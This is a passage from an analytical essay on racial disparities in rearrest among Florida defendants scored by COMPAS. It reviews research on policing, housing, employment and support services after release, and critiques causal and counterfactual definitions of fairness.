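This is exactly the pattern in the April claim, with parity at first and then a growing disparity, but nothing compounds. The disparity grows because the riskiest white defendants leave the comparison early. The numbers are invented, but the mix of defendants within a category that lumps together scores from 1 to 4 could easily differ by race.

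Bartlett and colleagues defend hazard ratios as valid descriptions of populations, but also suggest comparing the share of people who have had the event by fixed times, which is easier to interpret. For Florida, that would mean reporting the gap in rearrest at six, twelve and twenty-four months, each with a confidence interval. This would remove the confusion about who is still in the comparison, but it wouldn't show whether a widening gap comes from new disadvantage or from a mix of risks already present on the day of release. To find that out, we would need to measure the risks themselves.

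### What an arrest measures

The analysis so far treats arrests as a measure of offending, but arrests also depend on the police. Suppose each low-risk defendant, whatever their race, commits 0.85 offences a year on average, and police make an arrest for 10% of offences by white defendants and 13.5% of those by Black defendants. After one year, 8.1% of white and 10.8% of Black defendants have a new arrest, and after two years 15.6% and 20.5% do. The hazard ratio is 1.35 from the first day, but a study the size of Han and colleagues' would typically detect the difference in about month ten, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

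Han and colleagues cite research on unequal treatment at almost every stage, from the first emergency call through policing and sentencing to parole. In their causal graph, such treatment after release counts as context. A gap produced entirely by policing would therefore still be a serious failure of racial parity as they define it, but it would need a different remedy, because housing and job programmes would do little to reduce it.

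One objection to the policing explanation is that the COMPAS score draws on criminal history, which also consists largely of arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black suspects, then at the rates above a Black defendant with ten earlier arrests has committed about 74 offences, and a white defendant with the same record has committed 100. If each keeps offending at their previous rate, they will be arrested equally often in future. The bias in the record offsets the bias in the outcome, so the gap disappears among people with the same score.

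However, the offset only works for people with a long record. Someone assessed after a first arrest has almost no history for the bias to affect, but faces the same police after release. We would then expect a racial gap among low-risk defendants and little or none among high-risk ones, which is roughly what the Florida data show. This explanation is a conjecture, and others also fit the data. A useful check would be whether the gap is concentrated in offences that police find themselves, such as drug possession, or extends to those that victims report.

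Data errors also affect when a gap is detected. ProPublica made matching mistakes in 3.75% of a sample. If those mistakes were random, they would shrink a true ratio of 1.35 only to about 1.33.

People who move away are a bigger worry, because the records come from a single county. Suppose that 1% of the remaining white defendants leave Broward County each month, no Black defendants do, and the clerk's records omit every later arrest of those who left. Even if both groups behaved and were policed identically, the apparent hazard ratio would be 1.09 after nine months and 1.27 after two years. Unlike the random errors, this error grows with follow-up, so it would look like a widening disparity even in a well-powered interaction test. Statewide arrest records would include most of the missing arrests.

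## How do housing, employment and social support shape outcomes after release?

Han and colleagues suggest that Black defendants in Florida may have had less access to stable housing, jobs and social services after release than white defendants in the same risk category. The Florida records cover none of these, so the evidence must come from elsewhere. A lack of housing, for example, can explain a racial gap in rearrest only if it is more common among Black people after release and makes rearrest more likely. To explain a growing gap, either the lack of housing or its effect must grow too.

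### Housing and the old neighbourhood

Many people who leave prison return to the area they came from. In Michigan, about 60% settle within five miles of their old address, according to an estimate cited in *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* (Kirk, Barnes and colleagues, 2017). Those who move away may be more determined to avoid crime, so simply comparing them with those who return can't isolate the effect of moving on reoffending.

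In 2005 Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of the housing in New Orleans, and some prisoners who would otherwise have gone home had to live elsewhere. In *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism* (2009), the sociologist David Kirk used the storm to estimate the effect of moving. People who moved to a different parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) were 15 percentage points less likely to return to prison. This estimate assumes that the storm affected people's return to prison only by changing where they lived. That is open to doubt, because the storm also disrupted police, courts and employers in New Orleans.

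In *Residential change as a turning point in the life course of crime* (2012), Kirk followed people for three years to check whether moving only delayed a return to crime. The movers' hazard of returning to prison never exceeded that of the stayers. If moving had only postponed their return, it would have at some point, because the movers would have been catching up after the riskiest stayers had already gone back. So the benefit was not undone later, but this does not show that it grew, since an effect confined to the first year would also fit the finding.

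Kirk's next paper, *A natural experiment of the consequences of concentrating former prisoners* (2015), found that former prisoners reoffend more when many of them live close together. *You Can’t Go Home Again* (The Marshall Project, 2015) reports from his data on 5,400 people paroled in Louisiana that 22% of parolees returned to prison within a year where one in every 1,000 residents had recently left prison, compared with 34% in similarly poor places where five in every 1,000 had. *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods* (Pacific Standard) puts the increase at about 11% for each additional parolee per 1,000 residents, which is consistent with these two figures.

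Dispersing parolees would shift some crime to new places, but Kirk expects total crime to fall. If two neighbourhoods of equal size had one and five parolees per 1,000 residents, 32% of all the parolees would return to prison, because most would live in the neighbourhood with more parolees, where the risk of return is higher. If both neighbourhoods had three per 1,000, about 27% would return.

Kirk compared places, not racial groups, but his results are relevant to the racial gap because prison releases are concentrated in poor minority neighbourhoods, as Western and Sirois note in *Racialized Re-entry*. Black people therefore probably return to areas with more former prisoners, but the Louisiana figures do not measure how much of any racial gap this explains.

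Other research on moving is less encouraging. *Neighborhood Influences on Violent Reoffending Risk in Released Prisoners* found no significant difference in violent reoffending between 25,696 people in Sweden who moved to another neighbourhood after release and 21,530 who stayed. Reoffending was 7% higher for each standard deviation drop in neighbourhood income, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared periods that the same person had spent in richer and poorer areas. This suggests that people at higher risk tend to live in poorer areas, not that the areas raise their risk.

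The Swedish and Louisiana findings can both be true. Kirk's movers left their parish, and he counted returns to prison for breaking parole rules as well as for new crimes. A move across town may not separate people from old associates. Kirk and colleagues cite a study of Chicago adolescents in which moving within the city increased violence and leaving the city reduced it. But a larger change of surroundings doesn't always help. In Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment that began in 1995, families in very poor areas received vouchers for housing elsewhere. The Marshall Project reports that their sons were later arrested more often than boys in the control group.

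Kirk and colleagues then tested moving in a randomised trial in Maryland that offered six months of free rent. In the first round, they offered six men housing away from their home area and nine men housing within it. None of the fifteen had a new arrest within a year, compared with 5 of 23 men who had left prison shortly before without free housing, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). Because neither group in the trial had any arrests, this round can't separate the effect of moving from the effect of free rent.

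A second round compared eight men offered free housing elsewhere with seven who received no housing. The movers had fewer rearrests, but the numbers were again tiny, and in both rounds only half of the men offered a home elsewhere took it. A trial would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rearrest from 22% to 15%. All 30 participants were Black, so the trial could not compare races.

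### Finding work with a record

The evidence of a racial difference is strongest for employment. In 2001 the sociologist Devah Pager sent young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee with matched, fictitious CVs. They took turns to report a drug conviction. Her 2003 paper, *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, gives the share of applications that led to a callback:

| | No criminal record | Criminal record |
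|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 34% | 17% |
| Black applicants | 14% | 5% |

White applicants with a record did slightly better than Black applicants without one. A record halved white applicants' chances and reduced Black applicants' chances by nearly two thirds, and Pager argued that it intensifies the stigma Black applicants already face. The evidence for that argument is weaker, because the difference between these proportional drops was not statistically significant and a record reduced white applicants' chances by more percentage points.

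Pager and her colleagues later ran a similar experiment in New York. Western and Sirois report that, across the two cities, white applicants with a record received two to three times as many callbacks as Black applicants with equivalent CVs. They also point out that the experiments may overstate the disadvantage, because the experimenters choose employers at random, while real job seekers may avoid the ones that discriminate.

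Western and Sirois analysed interviews with 116 men and women who left Massachusetts prisons for Boston in 2012 and 2013. Interviewers spoke to them before release and four times in the year after, and asked about every job, including casual work for cash.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 36 | 58 | 22 |
| Months with paid work | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Average monthly earnings, counting months without work as zero | $1,384 | $700 | $756 |
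| Average monthly earnings when employed | $2,184 | $1,394 | $1,453 |
| Months back in custody | 9% | 4% | 10% |

After adjustment for health, education, criminal involvement and other differences, Black respondents earned $561 a month less than white respondents. About 60% of that gap was because they worked less often, and the rest was because their jobs paid less. The interviews suggest that white respondents more often found stable, well-paid work through people they knew. Unionised construction jobs in Boston often paid $40 to $50 an hour.

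The pay gap also widened over the year. By the end, white respondents with jobs averaged about $2,500 a month, whereas employed Black respondents averaged around $1,300 over the year. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a racial gap that grows after release. But part of the growth may come from a change in who was working. White employment peaked at 70% in the fourth month and then fell as more people went back to custody. If those with the lowest-paid jobs went back first, average pay among the rest would have risen even if nobody got a raise.

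The last row of the table counts against employment as an explanation for the Florida gap. In Boston, white respondents had better jobs than Black respondents but spent more than twice the share of their months back in custody. White respondents were also more involved in crime, and 77% had a history of drug addiction, compared with 39% of Black respondents. Work may still reduce crime, but something else outweighed its effect in Boston.

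White respondents started out worse off than Black respondents on the measures of housing and social support. They scored lower on an index that combined stable housing at release, a driving licence and a work-release job in prison, and they were more isolated in their first week out. With only 36 white respondents, all in one city, these differences could easily be unusual. The Boston data provide evidence of a racial gap in work and pay, but no evidence that Black respondents had worse housing or less social contact at release.

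The trials of job programmes summarised in *Recidivism and Barriers to Reintegration* (Castillo, Linardi and Petrie, 2024) had mostly disappointing results. One found that job referrals had no effect, another found only short-term benefits, and a third found no significant effect on employment or earnings. In the third, people in the programme had slightly more rearrests than the control group, perhaps because caseworkers watched them more closely. These trials are a poor test of whether work prevents rearrest, because a programme that doesn't get people into jobs can't show what effect a job would have.

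The choice of outcome also affects what a trial can find. Doleac (2023) explains in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime* that criminologists usually treat recidivism as a yes-or-no outcome, while desistance can mean committing fewer or less serious crimes. Someone who goes from ten offences a year to one, and is arrested once, counts as a recidivist even though they are desisting.

Some programmes give people money. The Center for Employment Opportunities, an American non-profit, paid people leaving prison in three instalments. Stocktonia (2025) describes a woman who received nearly $2,500 and spent it on interview clothes, groceries and bus fares. An independent evaluation suggests that the payments may have had lasting benefits, but the evaluators want further study before anyone relies on the estimated fall in reincarceration.

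### Support services in Pittsburgh

Han and colleagues rely most directly on the field experiment that Castillo and colleagues ran at a non-profit centre in Pittsburgh. The centre offers former prisoners food, clothing, help with identity documents, job advice and mentoring. Most clients come only once. The researchers randomly offered some clients $50 for returning three times within a year, others $50 for returning five times, and a control group nothing. They recruited 531 people and added records of 200 other clients to the control group.

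Both offers increased visits, as intended. People in the control group made 2.0 further visits on average, compared with 2.5 under the five-visit offer and 3.1 under the three-visit offer. The table shows how each offer changed the number of visits and the chance of a new arrest within three years. Standard errors are in brackets, and an effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

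| | Everyone | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-visit offer: extra visits | 1.16 | 1.88 | 0.49 |
| Three-visit offer: change in rearrest, percentage points | −5.7 (4.6) | −9.3 (7.4) | −0.4 (5.3) |
| Five-visit offer: extra visits | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Five-visit offer: change in rearrest, percentage points | +2.9 (5.9) | −1.1 (4.7) | +1.9 (9.6) |
| Estimated effect of one extra visit, percentage points | −6.2 (3.6) | −29.6 (12.4) | +19.6 (11.6) |

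Neither offer had a significant effect on rearrest, in the whole sample or in either racial group. The last row is an estimate of how a visit affects rearrest, based on the random offers. In its simplest form, the calculation divides an offer's effect on rearrest by its effect on visits. This assumes that an offer can affect rearrest only through visits, and not, for instance, through the $50.

Castillo and colleagues conclude that visits reduce rearrest and that Black participants account for the whole benefit, but their estimate of 29.6 percentage points per visit is hard to believe. Dividing the fall in rearrest by the number of extra visits gives about 5 points per visit for Black participants under the three-visit offer and about 1 point under the five-visit offer. Their method is more elaborate and allows for different responses in different groups, but that alone hardly accounts for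 a result six times as large. At 29.6 points per visit, 1.88 extra visits should have lowered rearrest by 56 points, yet the baseline rate in the study was only 30% and the measured fall was 9.3 points.

The experiment gives some reason to think that services helped Black participants, but no usable estimate of how much. It also doesn't show that Black people received less support, since Black and non-Black participants in the control group visited equally often. But Black participants reported slightly fewer other places to go for help. When paid to return, they used more counselling, mentoring and job support, the services associated with the largest falls in rearrest. Castillo and colleagues can't tell whether these services work better in general or only for the people who chose them.

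### How one setback leads to another

When Kirk and colleagues looked for apartments in Maryland, they found that a lack of income often worried landlords more than a criminal record did. Landlords wanted leases of six months or a year and feared that tenants would stop paying once the subsidy ended, which makes it hard for someone without a job to get a lease. The researchers had planned to pay rent for three months but had to pay for six.

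Not having a home can also make it harder to find work. In Pittsburgh, 70% to 80% of the services people used on their first visit were for immediate needs such as food, housing, clothing and identity documents. Among those who came at least five times, help with employment and other longer-term needs became prominent only from the fifth visit. This fits the idea that people have to meet their basic needs before they can look for work, although those who kept coming back may have had different needs from other clients. In Boston, people who scored higher on the index of housing, licence and work release were more likely to have a job, but the difference was not significant.

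Family ties connect housing and employment. The Marshall Project cites research that relatives, friends and former employers are the people most likely to help a released prisoner find work. Nancy La Vigne of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, therefore had doubts about dispersing parolees, because a man who moves away from bad influences may also move away from a relative who could have helped him get a job. Kirk answered that some relatives are themselves bad influences. A family that houses and supports someone for months may also lose patience, and then a person who can't find work loses both housing and contacts.

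Custody takes people out of the labour force, and legal and social barriers keep many of them out after release, as Riley, Kang-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe in *Locked Out of the Labor Market*. According to *Neighborhood effects and consequences of criminal justice contact*, people with a record often move to poorer neighbourhoods, and research has linked such moves to more reoffending. A new arrest can start this process again.

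Sociologists call this kind of process cumulative disadvantage. In a 2006 review, Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich distinguished two versions. In the first, which corresponds to compounding, a person's present position determines how much they gain or lose next, as with interest on a debt. In the second, which corresponds to accumulation, belonging to a group brings a new penalty in each period regardless of present position. Barbara Reskin argued in 2012 that racial disparities in housing, schooling, work, credit and criminal justice form a single system, because discrimination in one area creates disadvantages in the others.

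Links between areas such as housing and employment can make gaps compound even if no gap would do so alone. Suppose that 70% of a racial gap in housing, and 70% of one in employment, carries over from one period to the next. Each gap would fade by itself. But if each also adds 35% of its size to the other, two equal gaps grow by 5% per period. A one-off programme that closes the housing gap halves the total, but the employment gap then reopens the housing gap, and the total starts growing again at 5% per period. If real gaps behave like this, a trial of six months' free rent could help immediately without changing the long-run trend.

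The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas proposed a way to measure disadvantages that carry over from one area to another. They divide the total difference in how equally qualified people fare into *direct* discrimination, which is unequal treatment of people who look the same on paper, and *systemic* discrimination, which arises because earlier unfairness has made equally qualified people look different on paper.

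Suppose an employer calls back 30% of applicants who have had a recent job and 10% of those who haven't, whatever their race. Black and white applicants are equally able, but because earlier employers discriminated, only 40% of the Black applicants have had a recent job, compared with 60% of the white ones. The employer then calls back 22% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants. An experiment like Pager's, with matched CVs, would find no discrimination by this employer. Bohren, Hull and Imas would count the 4-point gap as systemic discrimination. If the employer also called back Black applicants 5 points less often, whether or not they had had a recent job, the total gap would be 9 points, of which the experiment would detect 5.

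None of the studies of released prisoners described here measures the whole loop between housing and employment. Researchers would have to estimate how much losing a home reduces a person's chance of having a job later, how much losing a job reduces their chance of having a home later, and whether either effect is larger for Black people.

### Why low-risk people might be affected most

The racial gap in Florida was clearest among defendants with low scores. Jacobs and Skeem (2021), in *Neighborhood Risk Factors for Recidivism*, tested a possible explanation called disadvantage saturation. On this account, people with many problems are likely to reoffend wherever they live, so a bad neighbourhood adds less to their risk than to the risk of someone with few problems.

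Jacobs and Skeem studied 2,218 people on probation in San Francisco with COMPAS scores. They split the group into thirds by risk and measured disadvantage and disorder in each person's neighbourhood. The disadvantage measure combined unemployment, income and poverty, and the disorder measure combined drug crime with signs such as litter and graffiti, which observers recorded from Google Street View. The outcome was a new arrest or the loss of probation within 1,000 days.

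For low-risk people, each additional standard deviation of disadvantage multiplied the hazard by 1.24, and each additional standard deviation of disorder by 1.35. According to the model, 28% of low-risk people would fail within a year in a neighbourhood two standard deviations above average in disadvantage, compared with 13% in a neighbourhood two standard deviations below average. Among high-risk people, the neighbourhood made little difference.

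This might explain why research that mixes all risk levels finds so little effect. *Recidivism in Context*, by Jacobs, Ashcraft and colleagues, pooled 48 results and found that neighbourhood disadvantage added almost nothing to the prediction of reoffending once other risk factors were known (odds ratio 1.03, not significant).

If the San Francisco estimate held in Florida, neighbourhoods could account for the adjusted hazard ratio of 1.25 only if low-risk Black defendants lived in areas about one standard deviation more disadvantaged than white defendants did. That is plausible in a segregated county. But Jacobs and Skeem recorded each person's address once, when probation began, and their model assumes that the neighbourhood raises the hazard by the same proportion throughout. A gap produced this way would be roughly constant from the first day, rather than absent for months and then growing.

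Even the constant effect is open to doubt. People were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, and the Swedish comparison of the same person in different places suggests that associations between neighbourhoods and outcomes can be misleading. Jacobs and Skeem also had to leave out many people who had no address in the city to map, often because they were homeless, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of having no home. Race still predicted recidivism after they adjusted for the COMPAS score and all their neighbourhood measures, so those measures did not fully explain the racial difference in San Francisco.

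Part of the contrast between low and high risk may be arithmetic. Suppose that hardship adds 0.3 percentage points to everyone's monthly chance of arrest. The hazard ratio is then 1.3 for someone whose chance was 1%, but only 1.06 for someone whose chance was 5%. In Florida, the raw gap between the shares of Black and white defendants with a new arrest by the end of the records was 5.3 percentage points in the low-risk group, 4.0 in the medium-risk group and 2.6 in the high-risk group. These figures are not adjusted for unequal follow-up, but the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. Low-risk defendants may therefore not have been unusually vulnerable.

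In Florida, Han and colleagues found no racial difference in any risk group in how often defendants went back to custody for missed probation appointments and similar violations. This counts somewhat against hardship as the main cause. People without a stable address, a phone or money for the bus should find it harder both to keep appointments and to avoid arrest. If Black defendants faced more of these difficulties than white defendants with the same scores, they should also have gone back to custody more often for such violations. The comparison isn't decisive, because officers have discretion over which violations to punish and many defendants may not have been on probation.

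The people in most of these studies also differ from the Florida defendants. In Boston they had spent an average of 33 months in prison, and in Pittsburgh their last incarceration averaged about two years. Either is long enough to lose a home, a job and many friends. The Florida defendants were scored after being booked into a county jail, and many of those with low scores probably returned to the same home and job within days. San Francisco's probationers are a closer match, but the evidence there is about their neighbourhoods, not whether they could find a home, a job or help.

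## What does the comparison hold fixed when disadvantage follows group lines?

Suppose unstable housing leads to rearrest and is more common in a minority group than in the majority. The minority will then have a higher rearrest rate, but a causal criterion of fairness doesn't necessarily count this as unfair. That depends on whether a person's housing changes when we change their race in the model.

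Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Within a year of release, 30% of people with unstable housing have a new arrest, compared with 10% of people with stable housing, whatever their race. In the minority 60% have unstable housing, and in the majority 30%. The groups are of equal size, and the risk score ignores both race and housing. The records will then show these rearrest rates for the minority and the majority:

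$$0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 22\%, \qquad 0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 16\%$$

If housing is a background variable that is only associated with race, intervening on race does not change it, so 45% of people across both groups have unstable housing whichever race we assign to everyone. If race instead affects housing, making housing a mediator, then 60% of people would have unstable housing if we assigned everyone to the minority, and 30% if we assigned everyone to the majority.

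| Status of housing | Rearrest in the records (minority, majority) | Rearrest if everyone were in the minority | Rearrest if everyone were in the majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, merely associated with race | 22%, 16% | 19% | 19% | holds |
| Effect of race | 22%, 16% | 22% | 16% | fails |

The records are the same in both rows, so we can't determine which row is right from any amount of data on race, housing and rearrest. We would need to know why the minority has worse housing.

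Family history can link a person's housing to their race even when their own race didn't cause the link. Suppose a bank once refused a woman a mortgage because of her race. Her grandchildren inherit less money and have worse housing as a result, and they also tend to share her race. Changing a grandchild's race in the model doesn't undo the bank's refusal, so the comparison holds this part of the housing gap fixed. The criterion can therefore miss an injustice to the grandmother that it would count if it had happened to the grandchild. The modeller can avoid this by treating the grandmother's race as a protected attribute too, which Silva describes as a value judgement.

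Comparing people with the same housing doesn't settle the matter either, because the racial gap disappears among them in both rows. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) notes that ethnic disparities in crime vanish after researchers control for certain socioeconomic factors, and concludes that ethnicity is not a cause of crime. But that result would only show that ethnicity has no effect apart from those factors, and it could still have an effect through them. The distinction matters for Beigang's own criterion, which lets a protected attribute influence a prediction as much as it influences the outcome. If housing is background, the criterion doesn't allow race to change a prediction of rearrest at all. If housing is an effect of race, it allows race to change the prediction by 6 points on average.

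### What follows from the Florida test

Han and colleagues prove that parity holds if context has no direct effect on the time to rearrest or to a return to custody. They tested that hypothesis and rejected it for low-risk defendants, but this doesn't by itself show that parity fails. In both rows of the table, housing affects rearrest, so a large enough study would reject the hypothesis, yet parity holds in the first row.

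Han and colleagues largely respect this limit. They conclude that factors beyond the score contribute to the disparity, which follows if their causal graph is right. But the graph fits badly with the explanation they favour, unequal access to housing after release. They describe the link between race and context as an association "instead of a causal one", which makes housing part of the background. Unequal access to housing would then explain the gap in the records without violating their criterion.

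Policing is different because an officer who is quicker to arrest people he perceives as Black would act differently if his perception changed. His behaviour is therefore an effect of perceived race, as is that of a landlord who turns away Black tenants. To represent either, the graph must include an arrow from race to context, and parity can then fail. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes only that context doesn't affect the two times directly.

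Parity can fail through the score even without that arrow. Han and colleagues say the score summarises race, age, criminal history and other background information. If race and housing both affect who gets a low score, intervening on race changes who is in the low-risk group, although it changes nobody's housing.

Suppose that 80% of majority members with stable housing get a low score, as do 60% of those with unstable housing. In the minority, the figures are 60% for those with stable housing and 20% for those with unstable housing. Housing is a background variable, and rearrest depends only on housing, as before.

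| Per 100 people | Low score, stable housing | Low score, unstable housing | Rearrest among people with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the majority | 44 | 27 | 17.6% |
| Everyone assigned to the minority | 33 | 9 | 14.3% |
| Actual majority in the records | 56 | 18 | 14.9% |
| Actual minority in the records | 24 | 12 | 16.7% |

The score counts unstable housing so heavily against minority members that few of those in unstable housing enter the low-risk group. Under the intervention, low-scoring minority members are therefore rearrested less often than low-scoring majority members, so parity fails. The gap runs the other way in the records, because the minority has worse housing to begin with. The result depends on the form of the score, since parity would hold in the low-risk group if unstable housing reduced the chance of a low score by the same proportion in both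 groups.

This example also illustrates Silva's general objection to comparisons of this form. If we intervene on race and then look only at people with low scores, we are comparing 71 people out of 100 with 42 out of 100, and the two groups are not made up of the same people. Silva calls such a contrast nonsensical as a measure of what race does to an individual. It can still describe how a scoring system sorts a population, but a difference within the low-risk group may come from the sorting and not from anything that happens after release.

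### When does the counterfactual history begin?

Whether housing counts as background also depends on when the imagined change of race takes place, because the change can affect only what comes after it. In *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 blog post about studies of discrimination, Greiner proposes placing the change at the moment when a decision-maker first perceives a person's race, and treating everything before that as given. Greiner warns that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for what happened earlier.

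The law doesn't normally blame an employer for discrimination by schools, so a study of hiring can compare applicants with the same education. Greiner contrasts this with a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and we may want the university to counteract the stereotyping's effects. Taking the students' preferences as given would excuse the disputed difference in spending.

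Interventional racial parity is a requirement on the whole criminal justice system, so no single decision-maker's first encounter could mark the start. Suppose that race causes the entire housing gap of 30 percentage points in the first example, with 15 points arising before arrest, 5 between arrest and release, and 10 after release.

| Start of the counterfactual history | Part of the housing gap that counts as an effect of race | Rearrest if everyone were in the minority | Rearrest if everyone were in the majority |
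|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 30 points | 22% | 16% |
| Arrest | 15 points | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Release | 10 points | 20% | 18% |

Starting the comparison at birth counts the most disadvantage but is hard to carry out, because someone who had grown up in another group might never have been arrested in Broward County and so would have no risk score. Starting at release avoids this problem, but the score already exists by then, so group membership can no longer act through it. The comparison then leaves out disadvantage caused by the police, the courts and the score itself. Han and colleagues measure rearrest from release but let race affect the score, so the counterfactual history in their graph has to begin before release.

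The length of the follow-up makes the choice more important. Suppose everyone returns from jail to their previous housing, and 5% of people have to move each month. Landlords discriminate in the same way throughout, so 60% of minority members and 30% of majority members who move end up in unstable housing. The housing gap in the records then stays at 30 points. If the counterfactual history begins at release, the part of the gap that counts as an effect of race is zero on the first day. It grows to 8 points after six months, 14 after a year and 21 after two years, as more people move.

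Under this comparison, fairness holds at first and then fails, as Han and colleagues claimed in April 2025. The result changes even though the landlords and the housing gap do not, because the modeller treated the first day's housing as given, and fewer people still live in that housing the longer they are out. If the counterfactual history began at birth, the same gap would count in full from that first day.

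### The objection that race is not a switch

The examples so far have assumed that it makes sense to change someone's race while keeping something else about them the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this often doesn't make sense for social categories such as race and sex.

They criticize *modularity*, the assumption that one can alter each causal link in a model without disturbing the others. In their example, a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the Pope's authority. If modularity held, we could send all Catholics to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass and the Pope's authority partly *constitute* Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen constitute water, so they are not effects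 of it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex in the Berkeley admissions case. The usual diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a bodily trait that happened to affect which subjects people choose. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, and that these meanings make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They would replace the causal diagram with one showing what makes up the category, and then debate which ways of acting on that category are wrongful.

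Housing could have the same status. If segregation and insecure housing are part of what it means to be Black in America, housing is neither a background variable nor an effect of race, and neither row of the first table corresponds to a sensible question. We can still ask how housing affects rearrest, because that doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race. In the example, if everyone had stable housing, the rearrest rate would be 10% in both groups.

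Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which theory of race the criterion needs. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary such a category in a single individual. This leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. Counterfactual fairness lets every effect of race change, so their argument partly misses its target when they say that the criterion keeps everything about a person the same except race. But they also ask how anyone knows which features don't depend on race, and the housing example shows that this question is serious.

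Even people who accept the counterfactual question can disagree about whom to compare. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman discusses an example by Lily Hu in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…* (2023). Jamal is a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart, Greg, might have the same average at the same school, 3.9 there after adjusting for the school's racial gap in grades, or 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after adjusting for the national gap. If an employer didn't call Jamal back and would have called back only the Greg with 3.9, the employer treated Jamal unfairly by the second comparison but fairly by the other two.

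### Varying perceived race

One reply is to vary how other people perceive someone's race, instead of race itself. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that this gives researchers something they could in principle manipulate and a definite moment when the treatment begins. They apply the idea to studies of race in death penalty decisions. Kusner and colleagues gave a similar reply in 2017, and Han and colleagues adopt it.

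The reply works best for a single encounter. An experimenter can change the name on a CV and keep everything else on the page the same. Even then, the name may change more than perceived race, since an employer might also take the applicant for a foreigner. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) shows that the effect of such a cue matches the effect of perceived race only for people whose perceived race the cue would change. If the name doesn't change the employer's impression of an applicant's race, we learn nothing from that application about the effect of perceived race.

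In the two years after release, a person meets many landlords, employers and police officers, and each meeting changes what the next person sees. Suppose a landlord rejects a man because he is Black, and an employer later rejects him because he has no fixed address. If we change only how the employer perceives his race, he still has no fixed address, and the employer appears blameless. If we change how everyone perceives his race from the day of release, he might have had an address when he applied for the job. The second comparison includes the landlord's discrimination, but no experiment with CVs can carry it out. It also requires everyone he meets to perceive his race differently for years, and losing a job or going to prison may itself change how others classify a person's race.

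Changing only how strangers perceive a person's race would also leave out disadvantages that don't depend on perception. In the Boston interviews, white people leaving prison more often found well-paid work through people they knew. If employers had perceived a Black respondent as white, he would still have had the same relatives and friends, with the same jobs. Perceived race is useful for studying how a landlord or an officer reacts, but it can't capture everything Han and colleagues mean by context.

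Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the reply altogether because people don't agree on what they perceive when they perceive race. That seems too strong for a study of CVs, where it is enough that the names change employers' decisions. Their objection is more convincing over a period of years, when the perceptions of many different people matter.

### How defenders answer

Silva calls the argument against race as a cause an "old favorite zombie". In his reconstruction, critics say that because race has many components and no obvious intervention controls them all, no aspect of race can be a meaningful cause. That doesn't follow, since a name can affect an employer's decision even if nobody can change all of race at once. Silva's answer refutes that conclusion, but it is confined to a footnote and doesn't address the question about modularity.

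Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) take up this difficulty in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They think it also arises for perceived race, since the perception of race is bound up with the perception of names and schools. Their solution uses two models at different levels of detail. If a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecks because the object is crimson or because it is red, and both are true. It would be a mistake to put both colours in one model and try to vary the redness while keeping the object crimson. Similarly, a detailed model can contain ancestry, appearance, names and addresses, and a coarser model can contain a single variable, race, that summarises them. Changing race means changing some of these features, so we don't have to hold them fixed.

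The summary is useful only if different ways of changing it have similar effects. Any change from red to blue stops the bird from pecking. But replacing the name Greg with Jamal on a CV may affect an employer differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues regard it as largely an empirical question whether race summarises such features well enough to serve as a cause. Summarising them well enough is harder over a long follow-up, because changing a name and changing an address could affect one employer similarly but have very different effects on two years of policing.

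They also suggest modeling future social positions as effects of race, because the outcome of a decision that nobody has made yet can't be part of what constitutes a person's race now. For the Florida defendants, this would mean that a person's housing on the day of release could be part of what constitutes their race, while their housing a year later would be an effect of it. How housing is classified again depends on the starting point.

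Mossé and colleagues concede that no purely factual boundary separates a category from its surroundings. They cite *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which an employer fired a gay man and the US Supreme Court had to decide whether this was sex discrimination. The answer depended on which woman he was compared with, and the facts about the firing could not settle that. The majority held fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to and compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job. The dissenters held fixed that he was gay and compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have lost hers.

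Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim offer a more technical answer in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), a toolkit from which Han and colleagues took their dashed line. It splits an observed disparity into three parts: the direct effect of the protected attribute on the outcome, the indirect effect through mediators, and the *spurious* effect, which comes from common causes. In the housing example, the whole 6-point gap is spurious if housing is background, and indirect if housing is an effect of race. "Spurious" is misleading here, since the difference in rearrest rates is real. But the split lets a reader who cares about the mortgage refused to a grandmother count a part of the gap that counterfactual fairness leaves out.

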